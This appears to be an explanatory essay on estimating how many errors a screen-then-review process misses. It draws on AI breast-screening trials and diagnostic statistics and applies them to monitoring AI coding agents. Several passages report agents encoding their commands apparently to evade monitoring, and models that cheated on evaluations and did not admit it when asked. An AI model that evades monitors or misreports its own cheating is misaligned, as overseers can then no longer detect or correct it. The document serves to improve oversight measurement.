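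Replacing a first reader with AI moves some of the work to the discussion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on old mammograms from two British screening centres. First readings fell by 46%, even counting the extra work on images the AI couldn't process, while discussions rose by 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that discussed only disagreements and 22% at the one that discussed every suspicion. After allowing for the longer time a discussion takes, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

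The workload also depends on whether the AI's planned threshold works in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of the same Google system in 12 British clinics, found that the thresholds needed resetting when the system ran on new images. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), the clinics raised the AI's threshold before routine use because they had too few staff to review all its flags. The share of images flagged for extra review then fell from about 11% to 7%.

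### Correct flags that people dismiss

ScreenTrustCAD also allows a comparison of how the experts treated flags from different sources. The totals for each combination of first readers imply the following:

| Flagged at first reading by | Images discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |
| Radiologists only | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
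| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |

The last two groups had similar yields, at about eight cancers per 1,000 flags from radiologists only and ten per 1,000 from AI only. Yet the experts recalled 30% of the women flagged only by radiologists and 5% of those flagged only by AI. Among the women recalled, 3% of those flagged only by radiologists had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by AI. The experts apparently wanted much stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag than on a colleague's. Dembrower and colleagues think the experts were more inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. Some of the difference may be justified, since radiologists can take a woman's medical history into account and the AI can't.

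This doesn't yet show whether the dismissed flags hid many cancers, because a woman who isn't recalled gets no further tests. Comparing programmes that acted more and less readily on flags from AI alone gives one clue. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for 10,889 women in Aberdeen, where people took another look whenever the AI flagged a case that had been read as normal.

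| Study | Flags from AI only | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* | 2,606 | 70 (3%) | 24 | 9 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 8 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 10 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 12 |

The German readers in the last row recalled about four to six times as large a share of the women as the others did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. So the stricter programmes probably didn't dismiss many cancers that further tests would have revealed at the time. The comparison is rough, because the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds and the numbers of cancers are small.

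The extra reviews in Aberdeen also had a respectable yield, finding one cancer per 122 images, compared with one per 103 in routine screening of the same women. Experts had already discussed and cleared four of the 11 women before the AI's conflicting result led to another look. In the coding example, it was doubtful whether a second engineer would catch bad sessions that the first had cleared. The four Aberdeen cases show that a second look at an item people have already cleared can succeed, at least when something new prompts it.

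Warren and colleagues knew which of the 45,602 women in their study received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Only long follow-up like this can show what happened to the women whose flags people dismissed. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, repeated the discussions for the study, once with the original two human verdicts and once with the AI in place of the second reader. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before the discussion and the share still flagged afterward.

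| When the cancer came to light | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Before the next screening | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| At the next screening | 13% | 5% | 34% | 8% |

At the first stage, the person and the AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but almost all of that advantage was gone after the discussion. The readers had overruled 93 correct flags from the AI, on 13 cancers found at that screening, 28 found before the next one and 52 found at the next one. The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the later cancers, and the readers dismissed 80 of them, or about three quarters.

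Many of those dismissals were reasonable given the evidence. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so it had correctly flagged the woman but gave the readers nothing useful to look at. In 24 it marked only the cancer, and in 20 it marked the cancer along with other, harmless spots. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI located one of them. A reader could therefore have confirmed about half of the 93 flags by looking where the AI pointed.

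The readers also dismissed 2,307 flags on women who had no cancer. Of all the dismissed flags, 3.9% belonged to women diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study. Recalling all the women whose flags were dismissed would have caused about 25 false alarms per cancer, compared with the programme's usual four to five. Doctors could defend either choice, depending on how much an earlier diagnosis is worth. But the more sensitive first stage didn't make the whole process much more sensitive. Detection after discussion was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be chance. In the companion study of the same Google system, detection rose by 17.7% in a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader. The two studies used different sets of women, but simulation results depend on assumptions about how people will respond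 to the AI's flags, and the readers in this study often rejected them.

Readers most often dismissed a flag because they had information that the AI didn't. In Aberdeen, 54% of the dismissed flags concerned something that had not visibly changed since the woman's previous mammogram, and another 30% concerned features that the reader recognised as benign. The readers in Warren's study had earlier images for 75% of the 93 wrongly dismissed cases, compared with half of all the images discussed with AI. Google's system doesn't use earlier images, and the readers knew this. An earlier image usually helps to rule out cancer, but it can mislead when a tumour grows slowly. Oversight teams may see something similar when an engineer clears a flagged session because the agent has done the same thing many times before.

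How often the AI is right also seems to affect whether people act on its warnings. PRAIM's software warned radiologists only when they had cleared images that it rated highly suspicious. It showed 2,233 warnings, fewer than one per 100 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077, about half, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancers. The warnings yielded about 91 cancers per 1,000, roughly ten times the yield of the flags in the four studies above. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. When they published, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also correct.

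A programme can also limit the reviewer's power to dismiss the strongest flags. Warren and colleagues suggest sending women straight to further tests when the AI is very confident. In MASAI's milder version, radiologists were told to recall women whose examinations scored in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

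## How can misses be counted when only flagged outputs are reviewed?

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, because the women develop symptoms. A company that monitors coding agents may never learn about a bad session that its screen didn't flag. If the agent copied private code to a public website and nobody noticed, the company will have recorded the session as good.

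In the coding example, the screen's queue holds 95 bad sessions and 990 good ones. If the company investigated all of them thoroughly, it would know the screen's positive predictive value, 8.8%, but not its sensitivity, which also depends on how many bad sessions never reached the queue. The queue would hold 95 bad sessions whether the screen caught 95% of 100 or 50% of 190.

### Verification bias

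*Verification bias* arises when researchers find out the truth mainly about the cases a test flagged, then calculate the test's accuracy from those cases. If the company investigates only flagged sessions, every bad session it knows of is one the screen caught. The screen's calculated sensitivity is therefore 100%, however many bad sessions it missed, and its calculated specificity is zero because every good session the company checked was a false alarm.

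*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors also check some of the unflagged cases. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer, and a biopsy shows who has it.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
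| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, so the scan is specific but not very sensitive. This correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors also picked patients with worrying symptoms, the five cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would overstate the cancer rate in the rest of that group.

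The corrected figure also depends on very few patients. The estimated sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The study found no missed cases among the women it checked, and one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

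### The second judge in a sequence

A second judge's measured accuracy can be wrong for the same reason. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) presents a model of a trial in which women with a normal mammogram go on to an MRI scan. A positive result on either test leads to a biopsy, so this is the parallel rule. The model's assumptions are that mammography finds 69% of cancers, that MRI would find 86%, and that both miss 9%. A cancer that both tests miss is discovered only if the woman has a procedure that reveals it, such as a preventive mastectomy, which is assumed to happen for 10% of women.

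In this model, the trial overstates MRI's sensitivity by 12%, reporting about 96% instead of 86%. A trial of MRI alone would overstate it by 14%. Nearly all the error comes from cancers that nobody ever finds.

MRI finds 86% of cancers on its own, but only 22 of every 31 (71%) that mammography misses. A trial that found every cancer would report the lower figure. So the reported 96% is a poor guide both to MRI on its own and to what it adds as a second test.

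Ringham and colleagues cite a large comparison of two kinds of mammography in which both tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers. The usual year of follow-up didn't reveal those 81, and the researchers learned of them only because they had planned a longer follow-up.

If errors are independent, 19 of the serial rule's 24 weekly misses are flagged sessions that the engineer cleared. These are much easier to count than the other five, which were never flagged, because a random 200 of the 989 cleared sessions would contain about four misses, while 200 unflagged sessions would contain about 0.1. A company that wants to estimate its total misses should therefore start by having someone recheck cleared sessions.

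### Random checks of unflagged outputs

To estimate the screen's misses, the company can have someone read a random sample of the 8,915 unflagged sessions. Suppose a perfect checker reads 1,000 and finds nothing wrong. If 0.3% of unflagged sessions were bad, a clean sample of this size would still occur about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the company can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is about 27 misses a week. The screen's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 78%, with 95 of 122 bad sessions flagged.

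If reviewers check *n* unflagged outputs and find no misses, the miss rate among unflagged outputs could still be about 3/*n*. Showing that the screen catches at least 90% of bad outputs requires ruling out more than about 10.6 misses, which takes about 2,500 checks with no misses found.

A good screen may well fail that test. If its true sensitivity is 95%, a sample of 2,500 contains 1.4 of its misses on average, and the checks find no misses only about a quarter of the time. At $10 each, the checks also cost $25,000, which is more than the cost of reading the queue for two weeks.

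Even a smaller sample gives jumpy results. With five misses a week, 1,000 checks would turn out as follows:

| Bad sessions found | How often | Best estimate of sensitivity | Could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 100% | 78% |
| 1 | 32% | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 9% | 84% | 63% |

The company can spread its checks over several weeks and pool the results, as long as nothing important changes in the meantime.

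The company can also use the screen's scores. On the bell curves from the earlier example, about three of the five missed sessions are among the 993 that scored just below the threshold, so reading those 993 would find most of the misses. It would not reveal bad sessions with very low scores, which worry an oversight team most. If the company then read 1,000 of the other 7,922 sessions and found no bad ones, there could still be 24 misses among them. Checks near the threshold find more bad sessions but hardly improve the guarantee about how many were missed.

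Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide checks among groups of outputs sorted by an AI model's confidence in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They simulated estimating the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on exam questions from 200 checked answers. Taking the same number of answers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, while sampling in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5 points. Both methods work even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, because the estimate weights each group by its true size. But the answers within each group have to be chosen at random. An engineer who opens whichever unflagged logs look interesting may find more misses, but can't use them to estimate how many remain.

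### Checks by a fallible reviewer

The calculations so far assume that the checker recognises every bad session. The company's engineer catches 80% of them, so 1,000 clean checks by the engineer are consistent with up to 33 misses instead of 27.

That is the optimistic case, because it assumes independent errors. With the earlier error correlation of 0.25, the engineer notices only 36% of the bad sessions that the screen misses. A thousand clean checks would then be consistent with up to about 74 misses and a sensitivity as low as 56%. Showing a sensitivity of 90% would take about 7,000 clean checks. The screen looks better in an audit by the same engineer when the two miss more of the same sessions.

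Choi and colleagues use a standard formula to correct for a fallible checker:

true share bad = (share the checker flags − checker's false alarm rate) / (checker's sensitivity − checker's false alarm rate)

It doesn't help when misses are this rare. The engineer would flag 2.04% of the unflagged sessions, compared with 2.00% if none were bad, and 1,000 checks are too few to distinguish the two rates. The company has to investigate each of the 20 or so flags instead. This removes the engineer's false alarms but doesn't recover the bad sessions the engineer passed.

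Using an AI judge as a cheaper checker wouldn't solve the problem. Choi and colleagues calculated whether people would need to label fewer outputs if they calibrated an AI judge that then graded everything, rather than grading a random sample themselves. Calibrating a judge took fewer labels for only six of 56 pairings of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. Many of the judges were right most of the time but accepted too many wrong answers.

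The checks need to be more accurate than the ordinary review. The checker could spend an hour on each session instead of two minutes, or look at records that the screen didn't use, such as network traffic and the final state of the files. The company should then judge flagged sessions by the same standard. *Differential verification*, in which flagged cases get a better check than unflagged ones, can bias the results in either direction, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. Here it would probably make the screen look better than it is, because a quick look at unflagged sessions would leave some of its misses undiscovered.

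### Planted bad outputs

Planted items can measure a screen's misses as well as a reviewer's false alarms. The company writes or stages sessions in which an agent misbehaves, mixes them into the stream, and counts how many the screen flags. If it flags 95 of 100, its sensitivity on such sessions is probably between 89% and 98%. Getting the same precision from random checks would take about 2,500 clean ones. Screening the planted sessions costs only a few dollars, though making them takes work. If the planted sessions also go through the engineer's queue unlabelled, the same test measures net sensitivity.

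The result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of the real dangerous actions in its test set. The two sets contained different dangers, so the gap doesn't come purely from the difference between real and synthetic cases. Still, a company that had tested only the synthetic leaks would have estimated a miss rate about a third of the rate for the real actions.

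Real cases are biased too, because they are the ones people were able to find. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an AI monitor used to detect models breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests. The institute estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may do worse on subtler examples, so the institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

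A company could use both real cases, which keep the test realistic, and planted cases, which cover dangers that haven't happened yet, but neither set can be used to estimate how often bad sessions occur.

### Reports from people who haven't seen the flags

Employees sometimes notice an agent misbehaving and report it without knowing what the screen decided. Those reports are a second way to find bad sessions. Health agencies use a second source of this kind to estimate how many cases of a disease they are missing, through a method called *capture-recapture*. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* is an example.

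Suppose employees report 20 bad sessions, and the screen had already flagged 19 of them. If the 20 are typical, the screen catches about 95% of all bad sessions. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives the usual formula for the total, which includes a correction for small numbers:

estimated total = (found by source 1 + 1) × (found by source 2 + 1) / (found by both + 1) − 1

The screen found 95 bad sessions and employees found 20, including 19 that the screen also found. Since the screen found 95% of the employees' sessions, the total is about 100. Together they found 96 different sessions, so about four were missed by both.

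The method can therefore estimate the number of shared misses only by assuming that they follow the pattern of independent errors. *Underreporting of Human Alveolar Echinococcosis, Germany*, a study of a rare parasitic disease that used three sources, lists the conditions. Every case must be real and have the same chance of being found, no cases may enter or leave the population during the count, and two sources must be independent of each other.

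Capture-recapture can undercount misses because some bad sessions are harder to find than others. Suppose again that 20 of the 100 bad sessions are well hidden, and that employees notice a quarter of the 80 plain ones and none of the hidden ones. If the screen also catches every plain session and no hidden ones, it flags all 20 sessions that employees report. Capture-recapture then estimates that there are 80 bad sessions and that the screen missed none, when it missed 20.

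The same failure occurs in real data from repeated stool tests for bowel cancer. In Fanshawe and colleagues' figures, the first test found nine of the ten cancers, and the second found eight of those nine. The tenth patient tested negative both times, so someone who knew only about patients with at least one positive result would calculate a total of nine cancers, with none missed.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe versions of the method that don't assume independence. One instead assumes that the two tests are as strongly associated among people with the disease as among those without it. A company could then measure the association on good sessions, which are plentiful, and apply it to bad ones. But the salmon tests described earlier shared misses and no false alarms, so the assumption would have been badly wrong for those fish.

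### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents allowed a real comparison between the monitor's flags and what employees reported on their own. When the company described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time. The monitor had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor reportedly flagged everything employees had reported, along with problems nobody had reported.

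This is good evidence that the monitor doesn't overlook misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy colleague to notice. It also shows that employees miss a lot. How well it measures sensitivity depends first on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged ten out of ten reported cases, its true sensitivity on such cases could still be as low as 74%. Flagging 30 out of 30 would raise that lower limit to 90%.

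Even a larger number of reported cases might not resemble the unreported ones. Some of OpenAI's agents had encoded their commands, apparently to get past monitoring. An employee is unlikely to spot that in passing, and a monitor that missed it would still have caught every reported case. OpenAI also said that it had found no real examples of sabotage or scheming, but it would have said the same if both the monitor and the employees had missed one.

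Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was not monitored. Any bad sessions in that traffic are also misses, but a random sample of monitored sessions can't include them. A company should therefore draw its random checks from a list of everything its agents did, rather than from the screen's records.

Asking the agents themselves is an unreliable way to find misses. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models that had cheated didn't consistently admit it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

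### Inferring the truth from agreement

If several judges examine the same outputs, their pattern of agreement contains some information about who is right. *Latent class models* use this pattern to estimate the prevalence and each judge's accuracy together, even when no output's true status is known.

Whether this is possible depends partly on having at least as many separate proportions as unknowns. Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts, which give three separate proportions, but there are five unknowns (the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity), so many different answers fit equally well. Three judges give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Two judges are also enough if they review two groups of outputs with different prevalence, such as sessions from two departments, because that gives six proportions for six unknowns.

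Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, list the assumptions behind this arithmetic. Each judge's accuracy must be the same in every group, and the judges must err independently. Allowing every possible dependence between three judges' errors adds eight unknowns that must be estimated from the same data.

When tests' errors overlap and the model doesn't account for the overlap, it counts shared mistakes as correct answers. Schoneberg and colleagues describe the most troublesome case as two inaccurate tests that work the same way alongside one accurate test that works differently. The model then overestimates the accuracy of the similar pair and underestimates that of the accurate test.

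In an extreme version of the coding example, suppose the company runs two identical copies of the screen and has the engineer read all 10,000 sessions. The copies always agree, so a latent class model can fit the results perfectly by treating the copies as infallible. The model would then estimate that 1,085 sessions are bad and that the engineer, who flags only 96 of those, misses 91% of them. Because the fit is perfect, checking it would not reveal the error. Two language models from different developers share fewer errors than two copies do, but enough to push the estimates in the same direction.

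Schoneberg and colleagues propose a method for dealing with the shortage of data. It starts from guesses about the accuracies and the overlap, then holds each fixed in turn while re-estimating the other. In their simulations, it did better than the usual Bayesian approach when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong, but worse when the guesses about overlap were wrong. This is a serious weakness for a company that doesn't know how far its judges' errors overlap, because it needs some outputs whose true status it knows to make a good guess.

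Using the models also requires all the judges to examine the same outputs, including unflagged ones. In an ordinary serial queue, the human reviewer sees only flagged outputs, so the company would have to pay for a random sample anyway. It would usually learn more by having someone establish the correct verdict on each output in that sample than by using the models.

### Auditing both judges on the same cases

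Amoei and colleagues propose a *paired-error audit* for hospitals considering an AI model. Clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, and evaluators grade both answers against a standard they set in advance. Each case is then a success for both, an error by one, or an error by both.

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half the 1.5% in the audit. The correlation between their errors is nevertheless modest, at about 0.10.

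Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. An audit of 1,000 cases can seldom show that a pair meets this standard. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time, because about seven shared errors are expected by chance and the audit would have to find two or fewer to rule out a rate above the limit. With 20,000 cases, such a pair would pass 60% of the time. When the margin of error includes the limit, they advise the hospital to grade more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

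The coding company would learn far more about shared false alarms than about shared misses from a paired audit of 1,000 random sessions. About 990 of the sessions would be good. The screen and the engineer would both wrongly flag about two of these if their errors were independent, and about 12 if the correlation were 0.25, so the company could probably detect the difference. But only about ten sessions would be bad, and on average both would miss 0.1 of them if their errors were independent and 0.3 if they were correlated. To learn about shared misses, the company has to audit a collection of bad sessions, either planted or from past incidents, though these may not be typical.

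As with random checks, a grader who has the same blind spots as the engineer would record some shared misses as shared successes.

### When to measure again

All these estimates are for a particular agent, screen and group of reviewers. A new agent may misbehave in ways that neither the screen nor the engineer has seen. A new screen sends the engineer different good sessions, which can change the engineer's specificity even if the screen is more accurate. New reviewers may trust the screen more than the old ones did. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can improve on average and still work less well with human reviewers, if its remaining errors shift to cases that people also get wrong. They recommend that hospitals repeat the audit after any important version change and keep grading samples from everyday use in between.

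Another, more general reason not to rely on old figures is that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, according to UK AI Security Institute tests reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Frequent changes to the system limit how much data a company can pool. At 250 random checks a week, it takes ten weeks to reach 2,500, and if the company replaces its agent after five, half of those checks will be of the old agent. Planted sessions work better here because the company can run all of them through a new screen in an afternoon. It can also run the new screen over stored logs from earlier weeks. At five cents each, screening the 8,915 unflagged logs from one week would cost about $450, plus an engineer's time to read whatever the new screen flags. Each bad session found this way is a previously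 uncounted miss by the old screen.
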